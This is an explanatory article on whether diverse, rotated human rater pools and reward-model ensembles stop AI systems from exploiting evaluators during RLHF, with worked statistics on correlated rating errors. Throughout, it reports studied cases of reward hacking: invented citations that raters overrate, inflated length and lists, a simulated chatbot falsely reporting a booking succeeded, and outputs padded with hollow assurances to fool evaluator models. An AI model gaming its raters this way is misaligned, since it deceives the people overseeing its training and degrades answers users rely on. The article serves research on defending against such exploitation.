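# Rater pool diversity and rotation as a defense against the exploitation of human evaluators

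## What is evaluator exploitation, and why might more raters prevent it?

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems use people's ratings of the systems' outputs to steer training, and often to measure whether it worked. Evaluator exploitation occurs when a system learns to produce outputs that earn high ratings without being correspondingly good, such as an answer with an impressive but invented source, or a confident explanation with a mistake that is hard to spot. This can happen without anyone intending it. If training favours whatever raises ratings, it also favours outputs that are rated highly because of flaws in the raters' judgment.

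Developers may be able to protect against evaluator exploitation by varying their raters, the people whose judgments they use to train or evaluate a model. A rater pool is everyone whose judgments are used in one training or evaluation process. Developers can recruit a diverse pool and can also rotate it, changing which raters judge which outputs. Similarly, developers combine several automatic scorers into an ensemble so that the faults of any single scorer matter less. Varying raters would help in the same way only if outputs that fool one rater often fail to fool others.

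### How ratings become training

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes the same sequence as standard. People first write good answers to various prompts, and a language model learns to imitate them. Raters then compare other model outputs. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt.

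A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these comparisons. It assigns each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y), and the common Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Raters should prefer A 50% of the time when the gap is zero, about 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

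In the last step, the language model, now called the policy because it chooses outputs, learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, τ × KL, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the starting model and τ controls how strongly that drift is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the policy may exploit the reward model's flaws instead of giving better answers.

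An exploit is a feature of an output that raises its rating without raising its quality. Overoptimization happens when training pushes a measured score so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of overoptimization in an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one reward model while scoring them with the other. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

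This test catches errors specific to one reward model. It would miss an error that the raters made throughout the data, since both halves would contain it. The usual fix is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest outputs (Bai and colleagues did so roughly every week) and retrain. This corrects a reward model that mispredicts the raters' judgments, but not a mistake that the raters keep making.

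### Overfitting a person

This can happen even without a reward model, as an invented example shows. A chatbot writes K answers to each question, a rater called Ana marks each out of ten, and the developer keeps the one she marks highest. K measures optimization pressure, or how hard the process selects for high ratings. Ninety per cent of the answers are ordinary and deserve the 6 that Ana gives them. Nine per cent are excellent and deserve the 8 she gives them. The remaining one per cent cite a web page that does not exist. They deserve a 3, but Ana gives them a 9 because she finds a citation reassuring and never clicks on links.

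| Answers per question (K) | Chance that a fake citation wins | Ana's average mark for the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.40 | 6.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 8.63 | 4.83 |

With ten answers to choose from, selection mostly works as the developer hoped. With a hundred, Ana gives the chosen answers even higher marks, but they are worse than if the developer had picked at random. Her blind spot was harmless while the outputs that hit it were rare, but selection made them common among the chosen answers.

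The numbers are made up, but real raters have shown Ana's habit. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred replies containing non-functional web addresses, even though the longer instructions had told workers to be very suspicious of any web link. The researchers called these addresses probably one of the simplest lies to debunk.

### The argument for a varied pool

Suppose a second rater, Ben, joins Ana, and Ben does click on links. He gives the fake citation a 3, its average falls to 6, and excellent answers win again. At K = 100 the average quality of the winner rises from 4.83 to about 8. Put generally, the case for the defense runs:

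1. Raters err differently, so an exploit that works on one often fails on another.
2. The policy has no information about which rater will judge a given output.
3. Training therefore rewards an exploit by its average effect across the pool.
4. So the policy gains only from exploits that work on average, and an exploit that depends on one person's quirks earns little or nothing.

In the discussion section of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that paid annotators are harder to game than product users. The model usually has no information about individual annotators, so it can only game them in ways that work "on average across the whole population of annotators". They did not test this argument. Their experiments used simulated product users, and the models learned to single out a vulnerable 2% of them.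 They make an exception for annotators who hold conversations with the model they are rating, as Bai and colleagues' workers did. Those conversations leak information about the annotators, which weakens premise 2.

Some exploits must fool much of the pool to succeed on average, while others need to sway only a few raters. Suppose a share s of the pool marks like Ana and the rest mark like Ben. The fake citation then averages 3 + 6s, so it beats an ordinary answer only when more than half the pool falls for it, and an excellent answer only when more than five in six do. A pool can therefore contain many Anas and still be safe, but only because raters like Ben give the fake citation a low mark. Other exploits are not marked down by anyone. If a tenth of the raters add two points for bold type and the rest are indifferent to it, bold type still raises the average by 0.2, and a policy that can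 add it without lowering quality still gains by doing so. A varied pool reduces the reward for such an exploit but does not eliminate it.

### The reply that human errors are systematic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the view of human error behind premise 1. He writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best model of their ratings therefore predicts their mistakes as well as their good judgments, and it correctly predicts high scores for the outputs that cause those mistakes. He argues that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized such ratings would be lethal.

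Yudkowsky does not discuss the size of rater pools in that passage, but we can infer how it matters. Any error in a rating has a shared part, which all raters in the pool make on the same output, and a rater-specific part, which tends to cancel when many people's ratings are averaged. Hiring more raters reduces only the rater-specific part. If Ben does not click on links either, the fake citation averages 9 again, and two thousand raters with the same habit would be no better than two. They might be slightly worse, because a reward model would learn the habit from less noisy ratings.

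His claim about lethality concerns a perfect maximizer, and training with a drift penalty is milder. The point about shared error applies to milder training too, but its importance depends on how much of the error raters share, which will differ between exploits. Williams and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that only some people have from basic limits that affect everyone equally, such as being unable to see everything a system did. In one of their simulated settings, a chatbot tries to book a ticket, receives an error, and learns to report that the booking went through. The user sees the conversation but not the error. A more sceptical user might ask for a confirmation number, but no mixture of raters reading only that conversation could reliably tell the lie from a true report.

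Formatting is a less clear-cut case. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined nearly 50,000 comparisons by members of the public on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two models. Preferred answers averaged 192 words, against 160 for rejected ones. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones, and bold type in 8% and 5%. Even this large, open crowd favoured particular formats, as the systematic-error view would predict. We can't tell from these comparisons how much of that preference is error, since longer answers with lists may also have been better. The researchers isolated the effect of formatting on automated judges by using pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, but they did not test people on those pairs.

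The same researchers partly blame reward-model faults on the small number and limited diversity of human labelers, which supports using a larger, more diverse pool, but another of their results complicates that case. They removed every comparison involving lists from a training set, then added back enough to make up 0.7% of the data, all with the list answer winning. The resulting reward model preferred lists 77.5% of the time, up from 51%. A single rater could supply 0.7% of a dataset. That rater's preference would be averaged out only if other raters had judged the same feature and disagreed, so a large pool is not sufficient.

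### Who does the rating

Published accounts of early RLHF projects describe small pools in which a few people did much of the work. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, 10 contractors from one firm supplied about a quarter of the data and 46 from another supplied the rest. The five most active provided about half. If judgments are averaged in proportion to each person's output, the 56 contractors are equivalent to at most about 18 people contributing equally, before accounting for any mistakes they share. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of their data, and they later gave priority tasks to a group of around 30.

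InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to make communication easier, and to save money they had most comparisons labelled by only one person each. With a single rating per comparison, no second rater can offset the first one's error on the same output. Any averaging happens inside the reward model, which fits one scoring rule to many people's ratings of different outputs. That can work if comparisons are assigned to raters more or less at random. It works less well if one person rates most of a topic, because the reward model then has few other ratings to offset that person's errors there.

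The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. They were selected partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group hired without screening. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labelers were 69.6% accurate on the remaining fifth, compared with 72.4% on the labelers who supplied the training data. This small gap is encouraging for a product that must serve people outside the labeling team, but it is ambiguous evidence about whether more raters would prevent exploitation, because either shared good judgment or shared blind spots would produce it.

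The workforce has since grown much larger. Oxford Economics counted 200,000 earning opportunities in the United States in 2024, but said relatively little is known about the people involved (*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry*, 2025). Scale AI, a data-labelling company, commissioned the study, according to Combs (2025) in *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'*. Mercor, another supplier of training data, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

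But a platform's headcount is a poor guide to how many people judge any one kind of output. The Chinese feature follows a worker on a project where several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. If one writer overlooks something in such criteria, the mistake can affect every answer that a developer later grades with them.

Working conditions may also lead different people to make the same mistakes. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' complaints. Hurried people probably skip the same checks. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that people rating outputs for OpenAI had cheated by using AI. If many raters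 consult the same chatbot, they will repeat its mistakes, however varied they are as people.

### Which diversity matters

Raters can differ in their values, their knowledge, or what fools them. Most research on rater diversity concerns values and perspectives. Homan and Taylor (2022), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, found that raters from different regions and annotation platforms gave significantly different judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations. Such differences are a good reason to recruit widely, since a system for everyone should not reflect the standards of one place. But raters with different values can still be fooled by the same thing, such as an invented citation.

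Raters with varied knowledge come closer to preventing exploitation, because a pharmacist will catch a wrong dosage that a lawyer misses. But this helps only indirectly, since the right specialist has to see the output and their rating must not be outweighed when the ratings are averaged. If one pharmacist spots an error and nine lawyers miss it, the output still gets nine good ratings.

The defense needs raters who differ in susceptibility, meaning how strongly each person responds to a given exploit. Age, nationality and profession are at best proxies for it. The screening for InstructGPT covered how labelers flagged sensitive content, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and which cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech for. The ranking test came closest to measuring susceptibility, but a labeler's rate of agreement with researchers doesn't show whether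 two labelers disagree with them on the same answers.

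## What do reward-model ensembles prevent, and what do they miss?

Experimenting on reward models is much cheaper than experimenting on people, so most of the direct evidence about this kind of defense comes from them. A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one training signal, in the hope that, as with Ana and Ben, one member's blind spot will not decide which outputs win. Experiments since 2023 have found that ensembles reduce overoptimization, but policies still learn exploits that work on every member.

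### How an ensemble scores an output

To build an ensemble, a developer usually trains k reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order in which a model sees its data. Every model then scores every output, giving scores r₁ to r_k, and a rule turns these into a single reward R. Three rules are common:

- Mean: R = m = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k
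- Worst case: R = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_k)
- Variance-penalized: R = m − λ × [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²] / k

The expression in square brackets, divided by k, is the variance of the scores. It is zero when all members agree and grows as they diverge, and λ controls how much that disagreement costs. An invented ensemble of five reward models shows how the rules differ, with λ set to 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
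|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fake citation, four models overrate it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.8 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Excellent, one model underrates it | 8, 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7.2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Fake citation, all five overrate it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The fake citation beats an ordinary answer when the five models' scores are averaged, even though one model scores it correctly. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules prevent that, but they also rank an excellent answer below an ordinary one because a single model underrates it. When all five models overrate the fake citation, it wins under every rule.

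### A test with a known truth

Testing whether an ensemble prevents overoptimization requires a measure of true quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a method introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which treats the judgments of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models to predict its choices. In some experiments they first reversed 25% of those choices, because human annotators disagree about that often. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds.

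The researchers first applied optimization pressure by picking the highest-scoring of n answers, with n as high as 12,500. When the labels were accurate, all three rules avoided overoptimization, and their picks scored up to about 30% higher on the gold model than those of single reward models. With noisy labels the advantage grew to as much as 75%, but the mean rule now overoptimized, so raising n beyond some point led to worse picks. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules still avoided overoptimization.

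Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small penalty (τ = 0.01) for drifting from the starting model. This combination did not noticeably reduce quality. Policies trained on a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large (τ = 0.2), which limited their improvement and left them considerably worse.

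Disagreement among the ensemble's members helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew by only about 20% while a policy trained with the variance penalty, but about 2.5-fold while one trained on the mean. The policy trained on the mean had apparently moved towards answers that some members overrated. Preventing this did not require a large ensemble, since four members did noticeably better than three and a fifth usually added little.

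Reversed labels resemble the mistakes of careless raters, so these results are encouraging about that kind of error, but not about the mistakes of raters who all fall for the same trick. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so no type of answer could systematically earn better labels than it deserved. An experiment designed this way cannot include the regular, predictable rating errors that Yudkowsky describes.

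### Exploits that every member shared

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used labels from people, including Bai and colleagues' comparisons of assistant replies. A reward model usually starts as a general language model that has learned from a large body of text (pretraining), and then learns to predict ratings (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

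The 25 reward models for each task and size had similar accuracies on ordinary held-out data, typically within about a percentage point of one another, but they often selected different outputs. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not.

This extra diversity improved the ensembles. Ensembles and single reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared their picks with the starting model's summaries. Ensembles with separate pretraining won 90.0% of these comparisons, ensembles with shared pretraining 87.3%, and single reward models 85.3%. These ensembles averaged their members' scores. With separate pretraining, the worst-case rule won 88.3%, but the choice of rule made little difference across the experiments.

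Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training score kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with separately pretrained ensembles. But the larger model was trained on the same ratings as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. When the researchers instead evaluated the outputs with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those ratings, they found more overoptimization.

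They then looked for specific exploits and found several that no ensemble had prevented:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the human comparisons had this format, against roughly 50% after training.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage that they copied from the post also doubled.
- When the researchers trained for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

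The last exploit is probably hard to avoid with any reward model that scores only factual accuracy, since a summary that makes few specific claims has few chances to be wrong. Ensembles brought only small gains on that task, and separate pretraining made little difference.

The raters contributed more to some of the other exploits than to others. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies. But lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so their overuse seems to have come from how the reward models generalized from the ratings. People who read the policy's new replies might have objected to all the lists, even though every reward model rewarded them.

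A variance penalty would not have caught these exploits, because the members agreed about them. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated their uncertainty well on borderline cases but underestimated it far from their training data. A policy can learn to produce outputs that far from the training data, where all members may err in the same direction. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues have since proved a general version of this for the mean rule in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). As an ensemble grows, training on it becomes equivalent to training on the average of all the reward models the same process could have produced. If those models' errors average to zero, the policy is as good as one trained on true quality, but otherwise it learns their shared bias.

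### Panels of evaluator models in 2026

The reward models of 2023 were small, and those in an ensemble differed in little besides their random seed. More recent experiments use general language models as evaluators, often from several developers, so their weaknesses should vary more.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. An evaluator model received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of repeated final answers and empty assurances that the conclusion was the only logical one.

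Averaging four evaluators built on models from four different developers made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. This is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than it would be with an ordinary average, because averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to an evaluator that assigns "Yes" a very low probability. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the combined score is equivalent to about 31%, compared with about 75% for an ordinary average. The policy therefore had to find wording that worked on most or all of the panel. However, one evaluator was the model being trained, so the panel was not fully independent of the policy.

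Rentschler and Roberts liken this to the systematic bias that remains after polling a group of people. A small amount of reliable information worked better than extra evaluators. When they showed a single evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. For a rater pool, this suggests that checking a few outputs thoroughly could help more than collecting many extra opinions, at least on tasks where someone can establish the right answer.

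Evaluators kept out of training can show how many of a policy's gains are exploits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and one evaluator model (the verifier) decided which items the policy's answer satisfied. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubric. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of the verifier's newly credited items, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected.

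With a weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Many exploits that worked on the weak verifier therefore failed on all three panel members, which supports using varied evaluators. But the panel members were also more capable than the weak verifier, and replacing it with one strong model removed most of the exploitation, keeping the rate at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on scientific ones, so the skill of individual raters may matter as much as the variety of the pool.

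The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes in nearly identical proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Both credited answers that met only part of a requirement, never stated the required point outright, or matched the topic but not the precise claim. We can't infer from this how well the two would have corrected each other, since evaluators can make the same kinds of mistakes on different answers.

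Shared instructions caused a further problem. When the three-model panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong verifier to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and the trained model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Human raters who all follow one set of guidelines could make the same mistake, even if the pool is diverse.

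Exploits can also work on evaluators that had no role in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a small judge model, and the policy learned to give a deceptive kind of answer. These answers also scored highly with a much larger judge, which is not very surprising, because the small judge had learned from the larger one's verdicts. But they also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, and the small policy outranked several far stronger models on a creative-writing benchmark. OpenAI made both the larger judge and GPT-4.1, so this is weaker evidence about evaluators from unrelated developers.

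### How many opinions a panel contains

A panel's effective number of evaluators is the number of fully independent evaluators whose average would be as reliable as the panel's, and it falls as the panel's errors overlap more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated it at 2.18 for a panel of nine language models. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

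Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found only about 1.5 effective judges among four reward models from three model families. They had no record of true quality in that test, so they measured each judge's errors against the scores of another model. They point out that random errors in that model's scores look exactly like errors that all the judges share. The true effective number could therefore be higher.

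They also compared rules for combining the reward models' scores on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. Five reward models scored 32 solutions to each of 120 problems. The plain mean picked a correct solution for 12 problems, the worst-case rule for 13, and the best single reward model for 9. No rule differed from the mean by more than chance could explain, including more elaborate ones that weighted the models by how their errors overlapped. The full ensemble beat the average single model by only about three percentage points. Its clearer benefit was less inflated scores for the winning solutions.

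This result doesn't refute Coste and colleagues' case for conservative rules, because the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Choosing among 32 solutions applies much less optimization pressure than choosing among 12,500, and the model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect that a better rule will fix an ensemble whose members make the same errors.

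Afrin and Shihab prove that developers cannot detect an error shared by all members of an ensemble from the ensemble's scores alone. If every member overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as they would be for an answer that really was two points better. Developers need information from outside the ensemble to distinguish the two cases.

### How a pool of people differs

A pool of people could be more diverse than any of these ensembles. Reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same ratings, and even Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained models had the same design and drew on the same collection of web text. People differ in schooling, jobs and experience, so one may already know a trick that another has never seen. But their attention and memory have similar limits, and developers make them more alike by screening them for agreement and giving them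 the same guidelines. A team recruited and trained by one firm may resemble an ensemble with shared pretraining. The comparison suggests that developers should recruit from different backgrounds instead of just hiring more people, but it cannot show whether people's errors overlap less than those of models.

Another difference is that every member of an ensemble scores every output, while InstructGPT's developers collected only one person's judgment for most comparisons. With a single rating, the worst case equals the mean and the variance is zero, so the conservative rules make no difference. The reward model also introduces its own errors, so a varied pool would not necessarily have prevented the excess of lists, which the raters had shown no sign of wanting. A developer may have reason to use both methods, because an ensemble can reduce errors in learning from ratings and a varied pool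 can reduce errors in the ratings themselves.

People give so few ratings largely because human rating is expensive. Fine-tuning several copies of an existing reward model takes relatively little computing, although pretraining each one separately takes much more. In one experiment, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all, which took about 700 hours on one high-end graphics processor. If five people each spent a minute rating every one of those 12.5 million answers, they would need more than a million hours in total. People can therefore judge only a small sample of what a policy produces, and a rare exploit may never reach a rater who would recognize it.

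Unlike a reward model, which applies the same standard to its millionth output as to its first, a human rater gets tired and may stop checking sources or skim a long answer. Fatigue, like time pressure, probably pushes different raters towards the same shortcuts, which makes a diverse pool less diverse in practice. But raters also learn as they work. A rater who discovers one invented citation may start checking the rest, while a reward model will keep making the same error until someone retrains it.

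A developer can freeze a reward model but not a human rater. With a frozen model, the developer can repeat a test exactly, or set the model aside during training and use it to check the finished policy. A rater may judge differently next month or may have left. This makes a human pool harder to test, but it may also make it harder to exploit, because a policy can make unlimited attempts against a frozen evaluator. But change alone is not enough to protect an evaluator. In Rentschler and Roberts's original experiment, the model being trained was also the evaluator, so the evaluator changed with every update, and the policy still exploited it.

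## How much exploitation can averaging over raters remove?

Simple statistics show how much averaging reduces rating errors, for both human raters and reward models. The reduction depends much more on how far raters' errors overlap than on how many raters a developer hires.

### Shared and rater-specific error

Suppose J raters mark the same output, whose true quality is q. Rater j's mark is

r_j = q + c + u_j

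where c is the shared error and u_j is the error specific to rater j. If everyone overrates invented citations, the extra points are part of c. If only Ana does, they are part of her u. Assume for now that all these errors average zero across outputs, and that the rater-specific errors are independent of c and of one another.

When the developer averages the marks, c stays as it was while the rater-specific errors partly cancel. Let S be the variance of c (its average squared size) and U the variance of each u_j. The sum of J independent errors has variance J × U, and dividing a sum by J divides its variance by J². The error in the average mark therefore has variance

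v = S + U/J

Ten raters cut the second term by 90% and a hundred cut it by 99%, but no number of raters reduces S.

The effective number of raters follows from this formula. Let ρ be the shared fraction of one rater's error variance, S / (S + U), which is also the correlation between any two raters' errors. An average over n fully independent raters would have an error variance of (S + U)/n. Setting that equal to v and solving for n gives

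n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, each rater counts as one independent rater. With any positive overlap, n levels off at 1/ρ as the pool grows, so a pool with ρ = 0.25 is never equivalent to more than four independent raters.

Afrin and Shihab trace the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Survey researchers face the same problem when respondents resemble one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the idea to experts' estimates and found that the upper limits on precision and value "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found that an extra expert whose opinion correlates with the existing ones usually adds very little information, a result they still called surprising.

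The formula still applies when some pairs of raters overlap more than others, as real raters do. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) prove in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that it gives the exact average performance of all groups of a given size if ρ is the average covariance between pairs divided by the average variance. A particular group can still do much better or worse than that average.

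Unequal workloads also matter less when raters' errors are correlated. The 56 contractors behind *WebGPT* were equivalent to at most about 18 people contributing equally. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, those 18 would be equivalent to 3.4 independent raters, and 56 equal contributors would be equivalent to only 3.8.

### How much people's errors overlap

Diebold and colleagues fitted the formula to a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States, which had 38 participants on average between 1968 and 2023. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80–0.84 for economic growth and 0.58–0.65 for inflation. For the shortest-range forecasts, averaging five people's forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation. Averaging fifteen raised the reductions only to 18.5% and 39%.

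These correlations are probably higher than those between raters' errors. Nobody in the survey could foresee the pandemic, so the forecasters shared a source of error that raters, who can see the whole output, mostly don't. But raters can also lack a crucial fact, as in the simulated booking that failed out of the user's sight, and then their errors would be about as correlated as the forecasters'.

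*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provides an estimate closer to rating work, using a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. For most items, people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Ten labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the type of item. By the formula, that implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of 6 to 12 effective raters. For the nine AI judges on the paper's main dataset, ρ was 0.39 and the ceiling was about 2.6.

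People's errors seem to overlap less than language models' errors do, but the study understates the human overlap because it took the majority label of the same 100 people as the correct answer. If most of them made the same mistake, that mistake counted as correct, and anyone who avoided it counted as wrong. The estimate therefore leaves out the most widely shared errors, which matter most for exploitation.

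People who work separately can still make the same errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) helps explain this by modelling each judge's opinion as a weighted average of several cues plus random noise. Two judges agree more when they give the cues similar weights, but their agreement also depends heavily on how correlated the cues are with each other. If long answers also tend to be confident and well formatted, a rater who goes by length and a rater who goes by tone will favour the same answers. In one case the paper cites, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast advertising sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Part of that correlation may come from people being right together, because it measures agreement between judgments, not between errors.

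In the same model, noisier raters are less correlated, so the effective number of raters can make a pool look more diverse when its average has become less accurate. Take 100 raters with a shared variance of 0.25 and a rater-specific variance of 0.75. They are equivalent to 3.9 independent raters, and their average has an error variance of 0.2575. If they become careless and the specific variance triples to 2.25, ρ falls to 0.1 and the effective number rises to 9.2, but the error variance of their average also rises slightly, to 0.2725. A developer comparing pools should therefore look at the variance that remains after averaging as well as ρ.

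### Selecting for high ratings

So far the outputs have been ordinary ones. Exploitation involves outputs that won because they scored well, and selection favours errors that happen to be large and positive. Suppose a policy writes K candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest average mark. The overstatement is the amount by which the winner's mark exceeds its true quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for errors with roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) or thinner tails,

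expected overstatement ≤ √(2v × log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. A constant bias adds to the overstatement but does not affect selection. A rater who gives every answer two extra points inflates the winner's mark without changing which answer wins.

The proof starts with any positive number λ. The largest of K errors is at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the sum of the terms e^(λ × error), because that sum includes the term for the largest error. With Gaussian-like tails, each term averages at most e^(λ²v/2), so the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) minimizes this expression and gives the bound. The bound also covers the winner, whose error cannot exceed the largest error.

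Now compare a pool with a single rater. One rater has error variance σ² = S + U, and a pool worth n effective raters has σ²/n. Their bounds are equal when

log K_pool = n × log K_one, or K_pool = (K_one)ⁿ

A pool therefore raises the number of candidates a policy must search to reach a given bound from K to Kⁿ, where n is the pool's effective number of raters. If 100 raters made independent errors, a bound that took 10 candidates to reach with one rater would take 10¹⁰⁰ with the pool, more than any policy could ever write. But overlap between raters' errors limits the effective number of raters.

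In the next table, each rater's error variance is 1 and ρ = 0.25. The last column gives the number of candidates at which the pool's bound equals the bound for one rater choosing among 10.

| Raters | Effective number | Error variance of the average | Shared part of that variance | Equivalent to one rater at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 25% | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 63% | about 320 |
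| 10 | 3.1 | 0.33 | 77% | about 1,200 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.26 | 97% | about 7,600 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 99.7% | about 9,700 |

With 100 raters and 10,000 candidates, the bound is 2.18, close to the 2.15 for one rater with 10 candidates. About 97% of the variance in the remaining error is shared, so adding another 900 raters would barely lower the bound. Reducing the overlap in their errors would lower it far more. At ρ = 0.1, a search using a very large pool could cover ten billion candidates before the bound reached 2.15. At ρ = 0.8, which Diebold and colleagues found for growth forecasts, it could cover only 18.

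These numbers compare bounds, and the actual differences are smaller because the bound is tight only for very large K. The largest of 10 standard Gaussian errors averages 1.54, well below the bound of 2.15. If we compare expected largest errors instead, the pool of 100 reaches the level of one rater with 10 candidates at about 500 candidates, not 7,600. At 10,000 candidates, its expected largest error equals that of one rater with about 25 candidates. The pool still helps a great deal, but K to the power n overstates how much.

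Afrin and Shihab checked their bounds in a simulation with Gaussian errors and up to eight judges and 32 candidates. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, partly because candidates also differ in quality, so the winner usually combines real merit with a lucky error rather than having the luckiest error of all.

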